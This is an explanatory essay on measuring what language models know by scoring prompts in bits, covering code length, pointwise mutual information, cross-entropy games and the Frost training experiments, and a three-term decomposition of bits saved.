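# Scoring prompts in bits to find out what a language model knows

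## How a prompt is scored in bits

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of any text, it returns a probability for every unit of text that might come next, and a chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a unit according to those probabilities. Researchers can also use the probabilities to score a prompt. They choose a text in advance, such as the correct answer to a question, a proof or a whole document, and measure how probable the model makes it with and without the prompt in front. The prompt's score is the difference, expressed in bits.

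Some researchers think that scoring prompts in bits is a better way to find out what a model knows than asking it test questions. Testing this claim requires an exact definition of the score, because researchers in this field measure several different quantities in bits.

### From next-token probabilities to code length

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A vocabulary may hold around 100,000 tokens; *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 100,277 for its counts. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a longer text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on up to the marker that ends the text. The target text is the text whose probability the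 researcher measures.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which quickly becomes tiny, so researchers take logarithms. The code length of a target text is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is the sum of the code lengths of its tokens. A token with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 adds 10. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has probability 1/64 and a code length of 6 bits. A model with no information about the next token would spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, giving each token a code length of about 17 bits.

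The name comes from data compression, which Claude Shannon linked to prediction in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and supplied the right letter after each miss. In one passage of 129 characters, including spaces, the person guessed 89 correctly. Shannon pointed out that a sender could replace those 89 with dashes and lose no information if the receiver had an identical twin of the guesser, because the twin would make the same guesses and the letters still written out would correct the misses. In a finer version of the experiment, he counted how many guesses each letter needed. He used these counts to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who has seen the previous 100 or so letters, compared with almost 4.8 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely.

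Anyone can copy a language model, so a sender and a receiver can use the same one, and arithmetic coding turns its probabilities into a file. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurs, divides that piece among the possible second symbols, and repeats this for each symbol that follows. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the letters "AIXI". A first letter A, with probability 0.45, leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45, and an I after it leaves 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters, the seven binary digits 0101010 are enough to identify an interval that lies wholly inside the remaining one. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the letters. The width of the final interval equals the probability of the text,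 and marking a place inside an interval of width w takes about −log2(w) bits, so a more probable text makes a shorter file. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) proves that the shortest string of bits that forces a model to output a given text is never shorter than the code length and exceeds it by less than 2 bits.

Cross-entropy is the average code length on real text, usually per token, and a lower value means better prediction. Developers train language models to minimise this average, so Delétang and colleagues describe ordinary training as training for maximum compression.

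Training software mostly uses natural logarithms, which give scores in "nats"; dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts them to bits. Different models split the same text into different tokens, so their bits per token are not comparable. *Byte Language Models* (2026) makes the standard correction by multiplying bits per token by the number of tokens in the text and dividing by the number of bytes. A cross-entropy of 2 nats per token, on text whose tokens average 4.5 bytes, comes to 0.64 bits per byte.

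The repair makes scores comparable, but they still depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Delétang and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia text with several tokenisers. A model with 38 million parameters compressed the test text to 6.4% of its size when each character was a token, but only to 9.0% with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. In a model with 200,000 parameters, the large vocabulary did better, at 19.3% against 22.9% for characters. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, counts the tokeniser, the separators, the formatting rules and any truncation as part of the code. A comparison of two prompts has to hold all of these fixed.

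### What a prompt saves

The bits saved by a prompt are the code length of the target without the prompt minus its code length with it. Since each code length is a logarithm, the difference is the logarithm of a ratio:

bits saved = log2 [ P(target | prompt) / P(target) ]

A prompt that saves b bits makes the target 2^b times as probable. One bit doubles the probability, and ten bits multiply it by 1,024. Pass defines the value of a prompt as this ratio for models that answer at once. Models that first write out their reasoning need a more elaborate definition. The calculation takes little compute. The researcher runs the model over the target twice, with and without the prompt, and adds up the differences in bits token by token. This requires a target to score and access to the model's token probabilities, but no sampling or grading of answers.

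The baseline "without the prompt" usually still contains some text. Pass treats any fixed background, such as a chat format or standing instructions, as part of the model, and measures only the effect of what is added to it. A quiz question can be counted as either background or prompt. If it is background, the score measures only the effect of a hint added to it. If it is part of the prompt, the score also includes how much the question itself raised the probability of the answer, which may be most of the total. A figure for bits saved therefore means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

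The score does not count the prompt's length. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) states that in compression where sender and receiver both hold a condition beforehand, only the description of the target counts. The prompt is the condition here, so a prompt that simply contains the answer can score very well, and a short prompt can outscore a long one. Pass observes that a single trigger token may raise the probability of a long output by hundreds of bits. The score is negative when a misleading prompt makes the target less probable than it would be with no prompt.

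A prompt also cannot save more bits than the target takes to encode without it. If a strong model already gives the right answer probability 1/2, the best prompt can save only 1 bit, while a weak model that starts at 1/1024 could save up to 10. Large savings may therefore accompany poor starting predictions, and ranking models by bits saved could put the worst one first.

Older work calls this ratio pointwise mutual information. Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), took it from Robert Fano's 1961 account of information theory and used it to find words that often occur together. They divided the probability of seeing two words together by the probability expected if the words were independent, then took the base-2 logarithm. With one word as the prompt and the other as the target, this can be rearranged into the formula above. In 44 million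 words of Associated Press text, "set" followed closely by "off" scored 6.2 bits, more than 64 times chance, while "set" followed by "about" scored −0.6. A prompt score uses a model's probabilities instead of corpus counts, so it describes the model rather than newspaper English.

### Why bits and accuracy come apart

Task accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer counts as correct. In the simplest set-up, the model gives its most probable answer, so accuracy depends only on which answer it ranks first. Two small examples show how much accuracy can differ from bits saved.

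Suppose a question has many possible answers. Without a prompt, the model assigns probability 1/1024 to the correct answer and 1/2 to one wrong answer. A prompt raises the correct answer to 1/4 and leaves that wrong answer at 1/2. The correct answer is now 256 times as probable, so its code length drops by 8 bits, from 10 to 2. Accuracy on this question stays at 0 because the wrong answer is still the most probable.

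Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a prompt raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51. The saving is log2(0.51/0.49), about 0.06 bits, while accuracy goes from 0 to 1.

Part of the gap arises because accuracy counts only the model's top answer. If the model in the first example drew its answers at random according to their probabilities, it would be right one time in four with the prompt and about one time in a thousand without, and repeated sampling would show the difference. The rest of the gap reflects a real difference between the two measures. The code length of the correct answer depends only on that answer's probability, while accuracy also depends on the probability of the most likely wrong answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) makes this point about individual questions. When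 probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either option had enough of it to compete with the correct answer. Knowing the average probability on wrong options across a dataset does not help much, because the average does not show how probability is divided among the wrong options on any single question.

In actual models, a prompt can show what an answer looks like without helping the model pick the right one. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that listing the options in a multiple-choice prompt greatly raises the total probability on those options, but substantially lowers accuracy for some models, including OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie.

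Code length, like accuracy, discards some information. The code length of the correct answer does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options, which are the subject of *Why Has Predicting* and related papers. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) analyzed 189 models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, and found that taking account of which wrong option a model preferred roughly doubled the statistical information each question gave about the model's ability. Ability estimates based on wrong answers alone had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the full estimates.

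Code length gives a finer scale than accuracy. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied how well benchmark results on small models predict results on large ones. Accuracy was noisy: on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of models with a billion parameters ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved versions of a training run. Switching to a score based on probabilities made comparisons more reliable. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a related problem. The developers' main test suite was too hard to show progress in the small models on which they tried out training data, so they scored those models by the bits per byte of the correct answers, and saw differences even at 190 million parameters. These results make a good case for code length as an early and steady gauge of improvement. They do not show that a small model that fails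 the hard test already has the ability, since a correct answer can become more probable for other reasons, such as better grammar or a better sense of how answers usually look.

### Three numbers that share a unit

Bits saved measure how much more probable one prompt makes one target text under one model. Readers easily confuse this measure with two other quantities in the same literature that are also expressed in bits.

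Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves, on average, in describing another, here the input to a task and the model's output. Pass contrasts the prompt score with a method of Sorensen and colleagues, who choose among prompt templates by the mutual information between inputs and outputs over many unlabelled examples. Their method looks for the template under which the model's outputs depend most on its inputs, without using the correct answers. If half the questions in a yes-or-no set have the answer yes, and a model always puts probability 0.99 on the wrong answer, its outputs follow the inputs almost perfectly and the mutual information is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. But measured against an unprompted probability of 1/2, the bits saved on each correct answer are about −5.6. Averaging the bits saved over a dataset also doesn't generally give the mutual information.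 For that, the targets would have to come from the model's own output distribution, and the unprompted probability would have to equal the average of all the prompted ones.

The remaining quantity is how well a model compresses a whole corpus with no special prompt, which measures how well it predicts that kind of text. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, while the program gzip reached 32.3%. The 8.3% excludes the model's parameters, which the receiver must also have, and counting them raises the figure to about 14,000%. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing what different models have already learned, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) does this, using pretrained models to compress outside corpora. However, a corpus score averages over everything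 in the text, including spelling, grammar, style and facts, so it doesn't show whether the model knows a particular fact or which prompt would bring it out.

### Two kinds of model and several senses of "know"

Developers first train a model only to predict text, which produces a base model. Most then train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason at length, which produces a post-trained model, such as the chatbots people use. The difference matters for both accuracy and code length. A base model given a question may continue with four more questions, because many documents contain lists of questions, and its accuracy then reflects a failure to follow the expected format. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) calls what a base model explicitly knows "ill-defined", because answering was never its main objective. Code lengths are available for both kinds of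 model, but post-training rewards preferred answers over accurate forecasts of text, so a post-trained model's probabilities may not predict text well.

"Know" here has its everyday meaning, that the model answers correctly when asked. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) calls this explicit knowledge, and gives the example that ants have six legs. It contrasts this with implicit knowledge, the relevant information contained in the model's probabilities. Shannon had earlier written that anyone speaking a language "possesses, implicitly, an enormous knowledge" of its statistics. His guessers could not have recited a table of letter frequencies, but their guesses revealed those frequencies. Later researchers tested language models in a similar way with cloze sentences, which are statements of fact with a blank to fill in.

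Implicit knowledge is a very broad category. *Cross-Entropy Games* gives the example of asking a model what cross-entropy it would incur on the sentence "what is your name?". No model of the paper's time could answer this when asked, but anyone with access to the model's probabilities can quickly compute the number. Few people would say that the model had known it all along. *Cognitive Training* defines a model's implicit knowledge more narrowly, as the set of questions that an algorithm can answer within a fixed computing budget when it has access to the model's probabilities. The budget is needed because an algorithm with unlimited computation could work out the answers without the model. Even with a modest budget, it is somewhat unclear how much of an answer comes from the model and how much from the algorithm.

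Other studies examine a model's internal activations, or how quickly it improves when trained on a few examples. They are looking for information that the model holds but its ordinary answers do not show, which is usually called latent knowledge. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability and an absent one may look the same to an observer who sees only what the model does unaided. Every claim to have found latent knowledge therefore rests on some further test, and different studies use different tests.

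A saving in bits is one possible test of what information a language model has stored. Suppose a prompt saves 8 bits on a correct answer that the model had failed to give. The model may already have stored the information, the prompt may have supplied it, or the prompt may only have shown the model what form an answer should take. We need evidence of how much of the saving comes from each, and of whether the model's share exceeds what its ordinary answers would have shown.

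## The argument that probabilities hold more than answers show

The most developed case for reading a model's probabilities is in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025), by Clément Hongler, of the Swiss university EPFL, and Andrew Emil. They revised it with three co-authors in *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026). All five work at Xent Labs, a company that wants to use the idea to test and train models. Its website, *From Games to General Capabilities*, describes pretrained models as containing patterns that are "not always accessible via naive prompting".

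### What sampling leaves out

The argument depends on the distinction between explicit knowledge, which a model shows in its sampled replies, and implicit knowledge, which an algorithm can compute from the model's probabilities. Explicit knowledge is always part of implicit knowledge, because sampling is an algorithm that uses those probabilities.

Explicit knowledge depends partly on how the tester chooses tokens. A model may pass when the tester always takes its most probable token and fail when the tester draws tokens at random, although its probabilities are the same in both cases. Explicit knowledge also depends on post-training, which can teach a model to refuse a question that its base version could have answered. *Cognitive Training* takes this as a reason to look at the probabilities instead. That works if the base model is available, but post-training changes probabilities as well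 as answers, so the refusing model's own probabilities may no longer favour the right answer.

*Cross-Entropy Games* illustrates the gap between a model's probabilities and its answers with a prompt that repeats the word "elephant" five times, then asks the model what five random animals it would name if it disregarded everything before. The repeated word still affects the answer, because the model can't simulate a copy of itself that never saw it. This limits what a model can report about itself, but a tester can get round the limit by deleting the elephants and asking again. The model's probabilities without the elephants show exactly how likely it would be to give any particular answer.

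The argument about the number of samples needed is more general. Suppose someone wants to know how probable a model finds a certain text of 100 tokens, and each token has probability 1/2 given the ones before it. The whole text then has probability P = 1/2^100. Seeing it once takes 1/P samples on average, or about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take some 40 quadrillion years at a million samples a second. A program with access to the probabilities can run the model over the text once and add up the code lengths of the 100 tokens. *Cognitive Training* concludes that access to probabilities is qualitatively different from access to samples.

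This is right for someone who can only sample whole replies to a fixed prompt. But someone who can also choose how the reply begins can work through the text one token at a time, supplying the text so far and sampling only the next token. With 1,000 samples at each of the 100 positions, or 100,000 in all, the estimated code length would typically be within about half a bit of the true one. The number of samples needed now depends on the probability of the least likely token rather than that of the whole text. Many chat services don't let users write the start of a reply, and the original argument still holds for those services.

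The argument shows only that the code length of a text takes a lot of sampling to estimate. Whether we can learn anything about ants or chess from it depends on how we use it.

### Three readings

*Cognitive Training* gives several ways to turn code lengths into answers. The simplest compares the probability of a statement s after two opening phrases:

true/false difference = log2 P(s | "The following statement is true:") − log2 P(s | "The following statement is false:")

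If the statement takes 20 bits after the first phrase, which says it is true, and 23 bits after the second, the 3-bit difference means the statement is eight times as probable after the first phrase. A simple classifier labels a statement true if it takes fewer bits after the first phrase than after the second. Averaging over several wordings of the phrases or the statement makes the result depend less on any one wording.

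The true/false difference measures how well the label predicts the statement. A more familiar method shows the model the statement, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of the two replies. The two methods can give different results. Popular myths often appear in lists of false claims, so the phrase "is false" may make them noticeably more probable. A wrong date for an obscure battle has probably never followed either phrase, so the difference may mostly reflect how people word true and false statements. *Cognitive Training* offers the formula without measuring its accuracy, but other researchers have compared measurements like this with the same model's ordinary answers.

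The value of a hint h for a problem q with reference solution x is the number of bits it saves on the solution:

value of hint = log2 P(x | q, h) − log2 P(x | q)

This is the prompt score with the question counted as background. *Cross-Entropy Games* suggests judging a new scientific article in a similar way, by whether its key idea makes other articles on the subject easier for a model to predict. Scoring a hint this way avoids asking the model to rate it, which the model may do badly, but someone has to supply the solution.

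One can also compare two models on the same text x in the same context c:

model difference = log2 P1(x | c) − log2 P2(x | c)

If the first model is the stronger one, a large difference picks out text to which it gives a much higher probability than the weaker one does. The authors think such text is interesting because only the stronger model can produce it. The stronger model will surely have memorised some of it. A variant in the earlier paper scores each passage twice with the same model, once given all the preceding text and once given only the last stretch of it. Passages that are improbable only with the shorter context may depend on something much earlier, such as a clue near the start of a story.

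### Games with a judge and a player

All these readings evaluate an existing text. One can also search for a text that scores well, and Hongler and Emil turn such searches into what they call cross-entropy games. Each game has a player and a judge, which may be the same model or different ones. The player writes text. The judge is a language model that writes nothing during scoring, and the game computes the player's reward from the judge's probabilities.

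A game is a short program that loads some text, asks the player for a string of limited length, checks any constraints on that string, and gives a reward. Rewards are sums and differences of code lengths under the judge. To check a constraint, the program can compare the probabilities the judge assigns to "true" and "false" after a statement such as "these two texts have no words in common". A player who breaks a rule must try again in the 2025 version, but only loses points in the 2026 version, which is meant for training.

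The basic game is reverse prompting. The player sees a text and writes a prefix for it, and the reward is higher the fewer bits the judge needs to encode the text after that prefix. This ranks moves exactly as bits saved would, since the code length without the prefix is the same for every move. The authors usually use bits saved as the reward because those scores vary less from one text to another. A player can do well by copying the text's rarest words into the prefix, but this is dull, so the authors limit the prefix to ten tokens and forbid any word that occurs in the text. The best prefix is then a kind of summary, chosen to help the judge predict the text. In other versions, the player writes one prefix that helps with three stories, or one that makes one story more probable and another less so.

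The developers' software, *Xent Benchmark*, has a public page where visitors can paste in the code of a game, such as the ten-token summary, and play it with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, as the judge. Another public game, the *Xent Creative Prompting Game*, uses the newer model Qwen3 and asks for a title for a short story. The score is the sum of two numbers: how much the story helps the model predict the title, and how much the title helps it predict the story. The page's sample story is about a cow that does differential geometry. "Cow mathematics" scores 11.0 + 15.3 = 26.3, and "skilled geometer cow morning beautiful physics greetings" scores 23.3 + 27.5 = 50.8. Few editors would prefer the second title, which is a list of keywords, but it scores higher because each word gives the model information about the story.

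The two halves of each of these scores would be equal if they came from a single joint distribution over titles and stories, because pointwise mutual information is the same in both directions. In each example, they differ by about 4 points. A title followed by a story is a different text from the story followed by the title, and a language model's probabilities for the two need not agree. So the information the title carries about the story, according to the model, has no single value.

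One game shows that a model could never make all its implicit knowledge explicit. White writes a text of 1,000 tokens, Black writes a prefix of up to 50 tokens for it, and White's reward is the code length of the text after the prefix. Some text is hardest to summarise in this way, and an algorithm with unlimited time could find it from the judge's probabilities. If White could reliably produce that text after reading the rules, Black could use the rules as the prefix, since they take fewer than 50 tokens. A judge that plays as White does would then find the text easy to predict, so it would not be the hardest to summarise. The authors compare this to the paradox of the shortest sentence that nobody can describe in ten words. The argument proves that there is a gap between implicit and explicit knowledge, although the missing knowledge has no obvious use.

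### From games to a benchmark

Hongler and Emil want to use sets of these games to measure general ability. They first discard games in which the best strategy depends on extremely small probabilities, which are mostly noise. To find these games, they raise every token probability below 1 divided by the vocabulary size up to that level, so that no token counts for more bits than it would under a uniform guess, and check whether the best strategy changes. They also require that a model's best score improve as it replays the game with access to its earlier results.

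Bits in an easy game are worth less than bits in a hard one, so the authors rescale scores by asking how many rounds a chosen reference model needs to reach the same level. They then choose games by how much practice at one helps with another:

transfer value of game 1 for game 2 = gain on game 2 after training on game 1 / gain on game 1 after the same training

The benchmark is the smallest set of games from which skills transfer well to every game in the area of interest. Finding that set exactly is computationally intractable, so one has to approximate it. A model's result is the spread of its scores across the set.

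The leaderboard on the *Xent Benchmark* page lists 12 models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 65.86, followed by Grok 4 with 63.22 and GPT-5 with 62.77, and GPT-5 nano is last with 23.27. Within the GPT-5 family, the full model ranks above mini and mini above nano, as one would expect of a sound test. But these scores are weak evidence of the players' implicit knowledge, because the benchmark takes probabilities only from the judge and evaluates the players by the text they write, as other benchmarks do. A high score shows skill at working out what will help the judge predict a text.

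### What the experiments tested

In the 2025 paper, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 played the ten-token summary game with GPT-2 as judge, on 20 texts for 32 rounds each. Each model's best score so far, averaged over the texts, kept rising until at least round 17. This is weak evidence of learning, because a best score can never fall. Even if a player's guesses got no better, each text would have a one-in-ten chance of a new best in round 10, and the average over 20 texts would rise in that round about 88% of the time. The paper also reports that average scores improved in the cases shown, but that results on individual texts were mixed and sometimes got worse.

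A second experiment measured transfer by training Qwen3 8B separately on three summary games, using 20,000 stories, and testing it on all three with 600 stories. Training on one game helped with others, but the amount depended on the direction. Training to summarise a single story helped more with the game that favours one story over another than training on that game helped with single-story summaries. All three games require a ten-token prefix and use the same judge, so the experiment doesn't show how well the skills transfer to less similar tasks.

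*Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) contains the most substantial test, in which the player fills a gap in a story. The player sees the first 8 tokens and a later passage of 64 tokens, and writes an 8-token bridge between them. The reward is the log probability of the bridge and the later passage together. The comparison method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt and trains it towards those that beat the group's average, so the model learns only from answers it happens to write.

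Frost training adds answers that the model did not generate. The judge turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and the reward varies smoothly with those numbers. A single backward pass, the calculation normally used to adjust a network during training, can therefore roughly estimate how the reward would change if any token in the answer were swapped for any other. The method then computes the exact rewards of the most promising swaps, excluding tokens to which the player assigns very low probability. If an altered answer scores higher than the original, it replaces the original in training.

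Renard and colleagues used Qwen3-14B as both player and judge, and gave Frost and GRPO the same number of judge evaluations, though Frost also used an extra backward pass. On 30 prompts late in training, the best of eight answers averaged −172.77 nats with Frost and −181.53 with GRPO, a gap of about 12.6 bits. Frost's best answer scored higher on 25 of the 30 prompts. On 19 prompts, GRPO's best answer just repeated the opening of the story, but Frost also scored higher on 10 of the other 11. The two methods' average rewards were close, so the benefit was mostly in variety and in the best answers. The experiment covers only one game and one model.

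This result supports part of the general argument, that the judge's computation contains information about answers nobody has sampled and that training can use it. However, the information is about what the judge assigns high probability to, which isn't always good writing. One story begins "Once upon a time, in a village" and resumes with "and learning new things every day!" GRPO's bridge, ", there lived a curious kiwi named", outscored all of Frost's, though it leaves the sentence ungrammatical. A character called Kiwi appears later in the passage, and mentioning a kiwi early presumably made that name easier to predict.

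*Cognitive Training* has the much larger aim of improving a model indefinitely by having another model invent new games for it. The paper derives a formula for choosing the next game that favors games that help with earlier ones, teach something new, raise outside test scores and have short code. Its only experiment is a simulation without any language model. Each of 256 games is a list of weights on 64 abstract skills, and training on a game increases the skills according to those weights. Over 2,048 steps, averaged across 64 randomly generated worlds, the formula did substantially better than choosing games at random, as long as it gave enough weight to novelty. With no weight on novelty, it did slightly worse than random. The simulation assumes that skills carry over neatly between games, so it can't be evidence that they do in real models. The paper postulates that these games could replace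 any other course of training tasks, and that a large enough model would keep discovering skills without limit.

### Crediting the model with the work of a search

The definition of implicit knowledge has its own problem, because *Cross-Entropy Games* puts no limit on the algorithm's computing time. The authors accept the consequences. If a model can tell whether a chess move is legal, then perfect chess is part of its implicit knowledge, because an algorithm could use the model to explore every possible continuation of the game. Likewise, under this definition, a model that can check a 3-colouring of a graph (three colours assigned to points so that no two linked points match) can also find one.

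The model contributes very little in these cases. A short conventional program can also check whether chess moves are legal. If that program replaced the model, the same search would find the same perfect moves, so by this definition the program would also count as knowing perfect chess. And since an algorithm with unlimited time doesn't need the model at all, an untrained network would have as much implicit knowledge of mathematics as the best model.

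The fixed computing budget in *Cognitive Training* is an improvement because it excludes perfect chess. But the paper doesn't say how large the budget should be, and any choice produces an odd cutoff. Trying every colouring of a graph with 12 points takes 3^12, or 531,441, checks, while 13 points take about 1.6 million. With a budget of a million checks, this method would give the same model implicit knowledge of how to colour every colourable graph of 12 points, but not every one of 13. The budget also doesn't exclude an algorithm that multiplies two long numbers without consulting the model, since that stays within any reasonable budget, and the definition still counts the product as something the model knows.

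A budget limits how much work the search can do, but it doesn't separate that work from the model's. That takes a comparison, which neither version of the definition includes. One could run the same algorithm, with the same budget, on an untrained network or a bare rule checker, and credit the model only with the improvement. The model would then get no credit for perfect chess or long multiplication, which the algorithm can do without it, but would still get credit for knowing how many legs an ant has. The comparison would also allow partial credit. *Cognitive Training* points out that a model may assign a higher probability to correct solutions than to incorrect ones even when it can't produce the correct ones, and that these probabilities can guide a search. If this guidance cuts the search from a billion attempts to a thousand, the model has contributed about 20 bits.

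The objection has little force against the true/false difference, the value of a hint or the comparison of two models. Each takes two passes over a text and a subtraction, and subtraction can't supply facts about the world. Reverse prompting is harder to judge, because the winning prefix may contain information that the model never had. A search may try thousands of prefixes, and it uses the target text to choose among them.

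## What a saving in bits is made of

Facts about the target and cues about its format can both save bits, and the model may use either poorly. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) derive an exact formula for how these effects add up. They wanted to know when a developer should put new data in a model's context and when to train the model on it, but the formula covers any text placed before a target.

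### The three-term formula

On average, over many prompts and answers:

bits saved = information in the context memory about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

The context memory is whatever the model computes from the prompt and keeps while it predicts. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, this is the key–value cache, which stores a set of numbers for each token read so far.

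To derive the formula, imagine a large collection of prompts, each with its correct answer. Let T(a) be the share of cases in which the answer is a, and T(a | m) the share among cases that leave the model with memory m. Let p0(a) be the probability the model gives the answer without the prompt, and p1(a | m) the probability with it. T describes the world, while p0 and p1 describe the model. The bits saved on one answer are the logarithm of p1(a | m) / p0(a). Multiplying and dividing this ratio by both T(a) and T(a | m) leaves it unchanged, but lets us break the logarithm into three pieces:

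log2 [p1(a | m) / p0(a)] = log2 [T(a | m) / T(a)] + log2 [T(a) / p0(a)] − log2 [T(a | m) / p1(a | m)]

Averaging each piece over the whole collection gives the formula.

The information term is the mutual information between the answer and the memory, which is the number of bits a perfect forecaster who knew T would save by reading the memory. Prior repair is the number of extra bits the unprompted model needs because the probabilities it gives to answers overall differ from their true frequencies. It is large if, for example, the model gives most of its probability to full sentences and the test requires single letters. Decoding loss is the number of extra bits the prompted model needs because its prediction is worse than the perfect forecaster's from the same memory.

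None of these averages can be negative, so a prompt that increases the number of bits on average must have a decoding loss larger than the other two terms together. Prior repair is the same for every prompt, even one that corrects nothing. In that case, an equal decoding loss cancels the prior repair.

Suppose the answers to a test are the letters A to D, each correct equally often. The unprompted model gives each letter a probability of 1/64 and the remaining 15/16 to other continuations, such as "The". A prompt that shows only the format raises each letter to 1/4. The correct letter now takes 2 bits instead of 6, so the prompt saves 4 bits. The information term is 0 because the prompt contains nothing about which letter is correct. Prior repair is log2((1/4)/(1/64)), which is 4 bits. Decoding loss is 0 because 1/4 for each letter is the best possible forecast from this prompt. If the tester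 compares only the four letters, accuracy is 25% with or without the prompt.

A hint added to the format names one letter and is right 70% of the time, with each of the other three letters correct 10% of the time. The hint carries 0.64 bits of information. A model that gave the named letter a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each would save 4.64 bits in all. A model that gave the named letter 0.97 and the others 0.01 each would lose 0.67 bits to overconfidence and save 3.98, slightly less than with the format alone, even though its accuracy would rise from 25% to 70%.

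### One saving, several splits

The size of each term depends on which cases we average over. The table splits the same 4-bit saving from the format prompt in three different ways.

| Collection of cases | Information | Prior repair | Decoding loss | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many questions, all with answers A to D | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Half the tests use A to D and half use 1 to 4, with each of the eight symbols at 1/64 before the prompt | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
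| A single question with one correct answer | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

If some tests use letters and others use digits, a prompt that shows the format rules out half of the possible answers, so 1 bit of the saving counts as information. If the collection contains only one question, the correct answer never varies, so no prompt can carry information about it in this technical sense. A prompt that gave the answer away would save 6 bits, and all of them would count as prior repair. Prior repair is therefore a correction to the answer format only when the collection is chosen so that little else needs correcting.

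It's also hard to measure the terms separately, because nobody knows the true distribution T for ordinary language. Chlon and Huang checked the formula on a simple regression problem in which every term has an exact expression, and their simulations agreed with it to within 0.005 bits. For text, they could put a lower bound on one of the terms.

The bound concerns decoding loss in GPT-2. Chlon and Huang placed four 64-token passages of Shakespeare in the model's context and measured its code length on other Shakespeare passages, which was 6.98 to 7.23 bits per token. They also trained a copy of GPT-2 on the four passages, with one small update for each, and this copy needed only 6.59 to 6.68 bits per token without a prompt. The cache keeps everything in the prompt, so the prompted model had access to all the data the copy learned from. The extra 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token it needed, depending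 on the passages, must therefore be decoding loss. The test passages had only their source in common with the prompt, so Chlon and Huang conclude that GPT-2 failed to carry out some of the prior repair the prompt made possible, meaning that it adapted to Shakespeare less than the four passages would allow.

In another test, GPT-2 received a list of four made-up facts, each pairing a key with one of eight words. The list contained 12 bits, of which GPT-2's answers to the four keys carried only 5.14. Newer models probably do better, but these results show that a low score may reflect poor use of a good prompt.

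### Why random labels can help

The formula implies that a prompt with no information about the answer can't save more than the prior repair on average. Chlon and Huang use this to explain a result about demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in a prompt, such as film reviews each followed by "positive" or "negative". In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones, and performance fell only marginally across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the overall format all mattered. When the model had no other indication of the possible labels, even random English words worked significantly better than no labels.

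According to Chlon and Huang, demonstrations with random labels still help because they show the format, the possible labels and the subject area. This fits the formula but doesn't fully explain better task performance. In the example with four equally likely letters, correcting the format saved 4 bits but left the choice among the letters at chance.

The missing part is what the model can already work out from the question. Suppose that, before any demonstrations, it gives the correct letter a probability of 1/40 and each wrong letter 1/80, with the remaining 15/16 again going to other text. A prompt that shows only the format multiplies all four letters' probabilities by 16, so the correct letter gets 2/5 and the others 1/5 each. The saving is 4 bits, as before. But if the tester takes the model's most probable output, that output changes from "The", the start of a sentence, to the correct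 letter. The model already favoured the correct letter over the other three, but the format problem hid this. A tester who compared only the four letters would have seen it without the prompt.

So a saving that consists entirely of prior repair may or may not reveal latent knowledge, and you can't tell which from the number of bits. For the random-label experiments, the formula gives only an upper limit on the saving, and Min and colleagues reported task performance rather than bits. Their result also depends on how a model was trained, so today's models may not treat wrong labels the same way. For example, models with extra training in learning from demonstrations relied almost entirely on simple features such as the format.

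### Deleting part of a prompt

We can learn more by deleting part of a prompt, running the model again, and measuring how much of the saving in bits is lost. The model has to process the remaining text from scratch, because in a transformer the cache entries for later tokens already reflect the deleted part. Hiding that part but keeping those entries would leave some of its information in place.

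Prior repair is the same with and without the deleted part, so it cancels out of the difference. The difference can still include the effect of the format. If a single line of the prompt shows that answers are letters, deleting that line raises the loss by 4 bits in the example above, and the formula includes those bits as an increase in decoding loss.

Chlon and Huang therefore pair each deletion with a matched one, which removes a part that has the same form but is irrelevant to the answer. Because the form is the same, any difference between the two deletions' effects on the bit count comes from content. For a prompt that includes a hint, the matched part could be a hint of the same length and wording for an unrelated question.

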